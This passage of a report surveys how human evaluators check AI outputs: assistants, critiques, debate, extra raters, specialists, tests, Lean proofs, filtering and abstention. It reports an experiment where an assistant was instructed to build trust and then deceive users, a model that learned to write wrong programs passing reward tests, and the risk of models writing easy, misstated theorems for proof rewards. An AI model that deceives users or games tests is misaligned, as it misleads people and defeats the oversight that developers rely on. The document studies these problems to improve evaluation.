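The assistant raised average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and cut the time per requirement by 25.9%. At these rates, a complete review took about 5.8 minutes without help and 4.3 with it. Unaided students therefore usually stopped well before the ten-minute limit, and some might have corrected more errors if they had used all the time.

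The clearest gains came on three requirements that involve searching many pages for a fact. Errors fell by 62% for the balance owed, 48% for the debtor's address and 47% for the last payment date. Law students could presumably understand these facts once they had found them, so the assistant probably helped more by saving effort than by supplying expertise.

Most of the errors it removed were not false approvals, however. The rates that Worledge and colleagues report for each requirement imply roughly these totals across 204 case reviews in each group:

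| Error | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a requirement that the case failed | 22 of 89 | 14 of 89 |
| Rejecting a requirement that the case met | 144 of 1,339 | 76 of 1,339 |

About nine tenths of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. False alarms matter to a court, but a developer who mainly wants to catch wrong outputs would care more about the false approvals in the top row. Overall accuracy also doesn't show which questions had fewer false approvals. On whether the amount requested matched the original complaint, students with the assistant missed just 1 of 18 defects, compared with 7 for students without it, but they raised more false alarms, so total errors fell by only 5%.

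The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time on average. Students who used it did about one percentage point better, but Worledge and colleagues could not rule out that this difference was due to chance. Students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly.

### Checking an agent's work

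Help that speeds up review may leave accuracy almost unchanged. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a new display for checking computer-use agents, models that operate a web browser on someone's behalf. The usual display is a long log of actions and screenshots. The new one added a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the relevant part of the log.

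Twelve employees of a technology company each judged eight answers, four with each display. They could use the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer. They took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new display and 271 seconds with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the old one, a difference of only two judgments out of 48.

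Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results imply that the new display did not reduce false approvals. Participants approved 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They made two more correct judgments with the new display, both on right answers that people using the old display had rejected.

People were also more confident when they approved a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The researchers had based the list of requirements on the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. The tick may have persuaded people not to check that requirement themselves.

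The experiment had too few participants to rule out either a useful gain or a loss in accuracy. But it shows why developers should not treat shorter reviews as evidence of better ones.

### When the help is wrong

Trusting help is most dangerous when the help is usually good. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) tested 917 people on questions about news and history videos. A control group had only the videos, while other participants also had an AI assistant. For one group, the assistant was helpful throughout. For another, it gave good answers in the first two rounds and mostly false but plausible ones in the third.

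The helpful assistant made people faster and more accurate. It raised accuracy by 27 to 35 percentage points on questions where people hadn't watched the relevant part of the video. But when the assistant was deceptive, accuracy on such questions fell to around 20%. In the control group, people who hadn't watched the relevant part of a longer video were right about half the time.

The deceptive assistant misled people much less if they had watched the relevant part of the video. Their accuracy was 9.4 points below the control group's for videos under a minute long and 5.1 points below it for longer ones. They chose to watch, so they may also have been more careful in other ways. But anyone could have checked an answer by watching a short clip, and people had up to 15 minutes for each round of three questions. Many of the errors were therefore effort-limited, and the assistant had encouraged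 them by making watching seem unnecessary.

Some people did become suspicious. On the short videos, people asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part for 15.7% of answers with the deceptive assistant, compared with 7.9% with the helpful one. But average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 in all groups, so a developer who used confidence to decide which answers to recheck would have missed most of the problem.

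This is close to a worst case, because Møller and colleagues instructed the assistant to earn people's trust for two rounds and then deceive them. An ordinary assistant is wrong less often, and usually no one has told it to deceive. But evaluators who see it give many good answers have the same reason to stop checking.

### Whether evaluators can judge a critique

Much of the case for AI help rests on the idea that checking a criticism is easier than finding the flaw. Saunders and colleagues give the example of software bugs, which are easier to verify than to find. AI help works well when the critique leads to something the evaluator can check independently, such as two conflicting sentences, a quote on a page or an input that crashes a program.

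Giving evaluators a critique works less well when they need expertise to judge the critique, a difficulty shared with the pointing-out test. A model's explanation of a drug interaction could still help a crowdworker if it mentions an official warning that they can look up. Otherwise, any gain in accuracy comes from the crowdworker trusting a critic that happens to be right.

McAleese and colleagues found signs of this difficulty when contractors compared critiques of code. The contractors agreed with each other more when they could see a description of a known bug, which nobody has in ordinary use. The researchers had planted bugs partly because they expected contractors to struggle with obscure claims and to overlook important problems that a critique left out.

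The debate experiments offer a partial solution, since the judge can compare two opposing arguments. But this depends on the debaters having information the judge lacks. When Jain and colleagues showed people AI arguments for and against each sentence, their accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below the 67.3% accuracy of people with no help. The fact-checker had not been trained to argue both sides, and people may have ignored the long text. The participants could also search the web themselves, whereas the judges of the story debates got all their evidence from the debaters.

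An experiment could measure how well evaluators judge critiques by mixing true ones with equally plausible false ones. If people accept 80% of the true critiques and 20% of the false ones, they are judging the critiques fairly well. If they accept 80% of both, they are in effect deferring to the critic. Giving some unaided evaluators two or three times as long would also show which of the errors exposed by true critiques are effort-limited. None of these trials tested whether unaided evaluators given a longer review could match people with help.

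Evaluators can also rely too much on a critic by assuming that whatever it doesn't flag is correct. Suppose a critic would catch 80 of 100 wrong outputs and an evaluator working alone would catch 60. If the evaluator checks everything independently, and their misses are unrelated to the critic's, both will miss only 8 wrong outputs. If the evaluator approves whatever the critic doesn't flag, at least 20 will be missed. In the code experiment, teams of contractors and critics were no more comprehensive than the critic alone, which suggests that people found little that the critic had missed. Training a model on verdicts from evaluators who defer to the critic would favour the errors that the critic misses, even if the evaluators could have found some of them without help.

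## Specialists, extra raters, tests and proofs as replacements for time

Critiques and debates help the evaluators a developer already has. The developer can also add more evaluators, hire better-qualified ones, or use a program to do part of the judging.

### More evaluators of the same kind

In the earlier mixture, the evaluator could find the errors in 60 of 100 wrong outputs, with a chance of $e^{-t/5}$ of still missing any one of them after $t$ minutes. Now suppose three people with the same abilities each spend ten minutes on every output without seeing each other's verdicts, and the developer rejects an output if any of them does. The chance that all three miss a findable error is

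$$(e^{-10/5})^3 = e^{-6} \approx 0.25\%$$

One person working for 30 minutes would miss the same share, because $e^{-30/5}$ is also $e^{-6}$. Either way, the developer pays for 30 minutes of work and approves all the other 40 wrong outputs.

Extra evaluators of the same kind are therefore mostly another way to add evaluation time. They may work better than giving one person more time, since a second person starts rested and has no early verdict to defend. But three people also raise more false alarms than one. The table assumes that each independently rejects 5% of correct outputs.

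| Rule | Findable errors approved (of 60) | Other errors approved (of 40) | Right outputs rejected (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ten-minute review | 8 | 40 | 5 |
| Three reviews, any one can reject | 0.15 | 40 | 14 |
| Three reviews, majority decides | 3 | 40 | 0.7 |

A majority vote works well against random lapses because two people rarely lapse on the same output. It can't supply knowledge that every rater lacks, and it can make the result worse when most raters share a false belief. Suppose only 30% of crowdworkers know that clarithromycin and colchicine interact, and the rest believe that they don't. A single crowdworker then gives the right verdict 30% of the time, a majority of three 22%, and a majority of nine only 10%. A developer who treated lopsided votes as reliable would be most confident in the wrong answer.

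Extra evaluators help more when each can find errors the others can't. If three evaluators were each unable to find an independent, random 40% of errors, only about 6% of errors would be beyond all three. Crowdworkers from the same platform are unlikely to differ that much, and even the 12 teaching experts in the EduPanel study all accepted the same mistake about DNA replication. When evaluators do differ, a majority vote can overrule the only one who recognized an error, so it would be better to treat a lone objection as a reason to check again.

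Adding more votes from the same AI judge also has diminishing returns. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, had a model judge the same mathematical solutions many times. Beyond a certain number of votes, the model rejected hardly any more wrong solutions, because extra votes only gave a better estimate of what it already tended to decide. The paper also describes an error that human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory.

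### What specialists cost

Specialists can supply expertise that other raters lack, but they are expensive. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test that compares models with professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. Graders from the relevant occupation read the request and any attached files, then rank two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

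Graders who were new to a task took 109 minutes, which would cost $86 at the median wage for their occupations. The true cost was probably higher, because OpenAI recruited unusually experienced people. Three graders judged each of three attempts at 220 tasks, making 1,980 comparisons per model. If each comparison took an hour, they would cost about $94,000 per model at the same wages. The 160,000 comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected for RLHF would cost about $7.6 million at that rate.

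Review can also use up most of the time a model saves. A professional took an average of 404 minutes to do one of these tasks, and GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast. But experts preferred its work to a professional's only 39% of the time. If someone reviewed each of GPT-5's attempts and redid the other 61%, the average task would take about 360 minutes, only 1.12 times as fast as without the model. For a model that succeeded 90% of the time, the total would fall to about 150 minutes, and over 70% of that would be review.

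Paying for specialists doesn't guarantee a reliable verdict either. In GDPval, two specialist graders agreed 71% of the time. If each comparison had one right answer and graders made independent mistakes, each grader would be right about 82% of the time and a majority of three about 92%. But graders also considered style and layout, so some disagreements were probably differences of taste, which more votes can't resolve.

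OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with experts 66% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute, and graders with similar agreement rates can still differ in important ways. In the study by Wen and colleagues, for example, the test-based reward matched human verdicts almost as well as two people matched each other, but training on it produced wrong programs that people approved more often.

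### Sending only some items to specialists

A developer who can't afford specialists for everything has to decide which items they see. Let $s$ be the chance that an output contains an error that a specialist would catch and the ordinary evaluator would miss, $L$ the cost of approving such an error, and $k$ the cost of the specialist's review. Sending the item is worthwhile when

$$sL > k$$

If a review costs $86 and the loss is $1,000, $s$ would have to be above 8.6%. A much smaller chance would be enough for a dangerous medical error.

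The hard part is estimating $s$. Asking evaluators to pass on whatever they feel unsure about is easy, but it misses the errors they don't suspect. For example, the students who failed Enke and colleagues' reasoning problems were mostly confident. Another possible signal is an AI system's uncertainty. Jain and colleagues used it to choose the 15% of sentences that people checked, which raised overall accuracy, but this method can't catch errors the system is confident about.

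A developer can sort answers by subject without anyone first noticing a problem. If 100 of 1,000 medical answers mention a combination of drugs, a pharmacist could review those 100 for a tenth of the cost of reviewing them all. The pharmacist should also check a random sample of the other 900 to estimate how many errors the sorting missed. If a sample of 100 contained no errors, the error rate among the rest would probably be below about 3%.

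### Tests

An evaluator who runs a program against a set of tests doesn't need to follow its code, and the computer runs the last test as thoroughly as the first. Tests therefore reduce effort-limited errors and some errors caused by a lack of expertise. But someone still has to choose the tests and know what the right results are.

A weak set of tests misses the same kinds of errors as a weak evaluator. Suppose a program fails on 1% of possible inputs. It would pass five randomly chosen tests 95% of the time and 34 tests 71% of the time. Reducing the chance of a false approval to 5% would take about 300 tests. If the failures all involve one unusual kind of input that the test writer never thinks of, even thousands of tests may not find them.

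Training makes this worse when the reward depends on the tests, because a model can learn to write wrong programs that pass them, as Wen and colleagues' model did. Adding more tests of the same kind is like giving the same evaluator more time. A developer would do better to have someone else write the final tests, preferably a specialist in how such programs fail, and to keep those tests out of training.

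### Formal proofs

A proof can cover every case, including those nobody would think to test. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer usually does the checking because there are so many steps. In Lean, the most popular such program among mathematicians, users write both the theorem and its proof as code, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules.

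Proof checkers are meant to take expertise and persuasion out of the process, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. A tired or underqualified reader may miss a gap in a confident argument, but a proof checker won't accept a step because it sounds right. It can also find errors that specialists have missed. While translating the classification of finite simple groups, a vast result in algebra, into the proof checker Lean, the company Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

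Until recently, formal proofs took too much work for most uses. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, required about 20 years of human labor. In September 2026, a group of Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to put a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and by November they could do it in 30 hours.

The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, holds that waves can stay extremely focused for only a short time. OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension on October 18, 2026, and produced a Lean version of the proof the next day, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026). OpenAI then published both versions.

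The Lean version lets people know that the steps are valid without relying on a reader's patience or knowledge of wave equations. Someone still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the local smoothing conjecture. If the code had covered only some dimensions, or defined a key quantity slightly differently, Lean would have accepted a correct proof of a different theorem. People also have to work out why the proof works. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts a form of "raw research data" and says the company asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

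### Checking what the theorem says

In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example of a misstated theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version that says only "natural numbers" is false, because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean would accept this version as a well-formed statement, but nobody could prove it.

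A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built one into the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced an exact equation with Lean's subtraction of natural numbers, which stops at zero. Because 6 − 20 then equals 0, 3 and 3 counted as a solution for 20, and likewise for every even number from 6 upwards. All six proof-checking programs that examined the result accepted it. Like evaluators with a shared gap, they all missed the same error, because they checked the proof but not what the statement meant.

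Honest mismatches also occur. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on open mathematical problems, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem and often covers only intermediate results. OpenAI never claimed that the code stated the main theorem in these cases, but a reader might assume that it did.

Checking a statement can take much less work than checking its proof. One of the October papers spends 199 pages proving that a large region contains no zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The formal statement of this result is nine lines long and uses a standard definition (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*), so a specialist could check it carefully in an afternoon.

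Other statements are much harder to check. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them written by AI, and in November 2026 Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. Xena still gives one reason for confidence, which is that Axiom's code proves the statement. An accidental mistake in a definition would often make the theorem false, as in the Fermat example, and so impossible to prove. This is less reassuring if the developer rewards a model for any proof that Lean accepts, because the model could learn to write statements that are easy to prove.

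Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that a successful Lean check doesn't show that the written proof is correct, because the AI that translated it may have changed the argument. They found such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The theorem in the code is still proved. Cole (2026) reports in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* that Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, considers misstated problems serious but is less worried about differences in how a proof is argued. Such differences matter more to a developer who wants to train a model to write good explanations, since the Lean check doesn't grade the explanation.

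DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object more broadly in *The Industrialization of Noise*, arguing that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading, criticising and using it, and that large numbers of machine-made proofs will exhaust their limited attention. They are right that attention is still scarce, and a statement that rests on thousands of lines of definitions needs a lot of it. But when the statement is short, formal checking greatly reduces the attention needed to establish that a theorem is true, even if it does little to help people understand why.

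The method's main limit for ordinary AI outputs is that someone has to express the claim in formal terms. Developers can do this for theorems and some properties of programs. A proof checker could confirm that a conclusion follows from stated facts about colchicine, but not that those facts are true.

### Filtering before expert review

When there is no formal proof, an AI filter can at least reduce how much experts have to read. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes a model's attempts at ten research-level problems and notes that their correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Most attempts at problems this hard are wrong, so experts spend most of their time rejecting them.

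Nie and colleagues designed their filter for this situation. It is meant to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while rejecting no more than a set share of valid ones, such as 5%. They call this one-sided verification because it strictly limits only one kind of mistake. Accuracy would be a poor goal, since a filter that rejected everything would be 95% accurate if 95% of solutions were invalid.

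Their method, OSVerify, separates finding errors from checking them:

1. A model splits the solution into halves and then quarters, and looks for possible errors in the whole and in each part.
2. A second step checks each suspected error against the full solution, usually 16 times, and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution.
3. The filter rejects the solution if any one suspected error gets enough votes. Otherwise, the solution goes to an expert.

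The second step works because judging a specific suspected error is easier than judging a whole solution. On research-level problems, the same model scored 0.68 at separating good from bad when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging suspected errors, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The benefit to experts depends on how rare valid solutions are. Let $p$ be the share of solutions that are valid, $r$ the share of invalid ones that the filter rejects, and $m$ the share of valid ones that it wrongly rejects. For each valid solution that gets through, experts have to review an average of

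$$1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-r)}{p(1-m)}$$

solutions. The table applies this to results on problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, if 5% of solutions were valid and each filter could wrongly reject 5% of those.

| Filter | Invalid solutions rejected | Expert reviews per valid solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20 |
| 16 votes on the whole solution | 38.4% | 13.3 |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 6.9 |
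| OSVerify with extra training for the second step | 89.6% | 3.1 |

Averaged across Nie and colleagues' tests, OSVerify left experts 46% fewer invalid solutions to review than voting did, or 57% fewer with the extra training. The gain was smaller on research problems, where even the trained version let through about 38% of invalid solutions. They deliberately used weaker models to imitate problems beyond a model's ability. They also set each filter's threshold using the same solutions they tested it on, so results on new problems might be somewhat worse.

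With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed, and human experts confirmed them. The papers' main conclusions still held after corrections.

Filtering gives an expert more time for each remaining solution, which helps with effort-limited errors, and it makes using specialists affordable. It doesn't make the expert better at judging those solutions. The invalid ones that get through may also be harder than average for people, because they are the ones whose errors an AI couldn't find. Experts can also rely too much on a filter, just as evaluators can on a critic.

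### Waiting for outcomes

Some missing evidence becomes available with time, without any work by the evaluator. Once a forecast has come true or failed, or a program has crashed or kept running, a developer can replace the evaluator's guess with the actual outcome. For example, some of what we know about the danger of combining colchicine and clarithromycin comes from a study of patients who took both drugs.

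A single outcome is often weak evidence. About 10% of those patients died, so most people who followed the model's bad advice would survive. If the true risk were 10%, all 20 patients in a group would survive about 12% of the time. Waiting is also unacceptable when the outcome is a death that a pharmacist could have prevented, so waiting for outcomes suits claims that are safe to act on or that nobody needs to act on yet.

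Outcomes can also give a biased picture. If a developer releases only approved outputs, it learns which approvals were wrong but not which rejected outputs would have worked. Releasing a small random sample of rejected outputs, where this is safe, would let the developer estimate how many would have worked.

Later evidence is useful only if evaluators find it. In Aslett and colleagues' experiments, searching online misled people about false articles almost as much three to six months after publication as it did shortly after publication, even though more reliable information should have been available by then. For outcome-based labels, a developer should decide in advance which source to use to judge each claim, such as a published dataset or an official record.

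### Letting evaluators answer "cannot tell"

When no evidence is available, a developer can at least avoid forcing a guess. Zhai and colleagues did this by marking some questions in Humanity's Last Exam as uncertain. If they had been required to choose, many of those questions would have received labels that looked confident but had little evidence to support them.

Evaluators who abstain when they lack evidence avoid wrongly approving a claim and show which items need more evidence or a specialist, though the claim remains unsettled. Abstaining works best when the evidence is obviously missing, as with a statistic credited to an unpublished dataset. It is less effective when evaluators lack expertise, because those who hold a misconception usually don't know they should abstain.

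Evaluators should be paid enough for abstaining to make it worthwhile. Under Wen and colleagues' pay scheme for programming evaluators, "unsure" paid no more than a wrong verdict at 75% confidence, so an evaluator trying to maximize their pay would never choose it. If a developer instead paid $4 for a right verdict, $3 for "cannot tell" and nothing for a wrong verdict, an evaluator would earn more on average by abstaining whenever their chance of being right was below 75%.

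But an evaluator could then collect $3 by abstaining without reading anything. To discourage this, the developer could give a sample of the abstentions to other evaluators with the same tools and more time. If they can settle most of those items, the first evaluator was probably abstaining to save effort.

The developer also has to decide how abstentions affect training. Leaving the unrated outputs out of training would neither reward nor penalize uncheckable claims. Counting them as rejections would discourage invented statistics, but also true claims that rest on private evidence.

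### Matching remedies to errors

| Remedy | Effort-limited errors | Expertise gaps | Evidence gaps | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More evaluators with the same background | Removes most | Little effect | No effect | More false alarms if any one can reject |
| Evaluators with different backgrounds | Removes most | Removes gaps they don't all share | Helps only if one of them has the evidence | A majority can outvote the one who knows |
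| Specialists | Some remain | Removes many | No effect without new evidence | About $86 or more per review in GDPval |
| Tests | Removes those the tests cover | Helps if a skilled person writes the tests | Shows how a program behaves on the tested inputs | Models can learn to pass weak tests |
| Formal proofs | Removes those in checking the steps | Removes those in checking the steps | Can't establish facts about the world | Someone must check the statement |
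| Filtering before expert review | Gives experts more time per item | Makes specialists affordable | No effect | Discards some valid work |
| Later outcomes | Reveals some | Reveals some | Closes those that the outcome settles | Delay, and harm in the meantime |
| "Cannot tell" | Little effect | Helps only if evaluators know their limits | Prevents guesses but doesn't settle the claim | Evaluators may abstain to avoid work |
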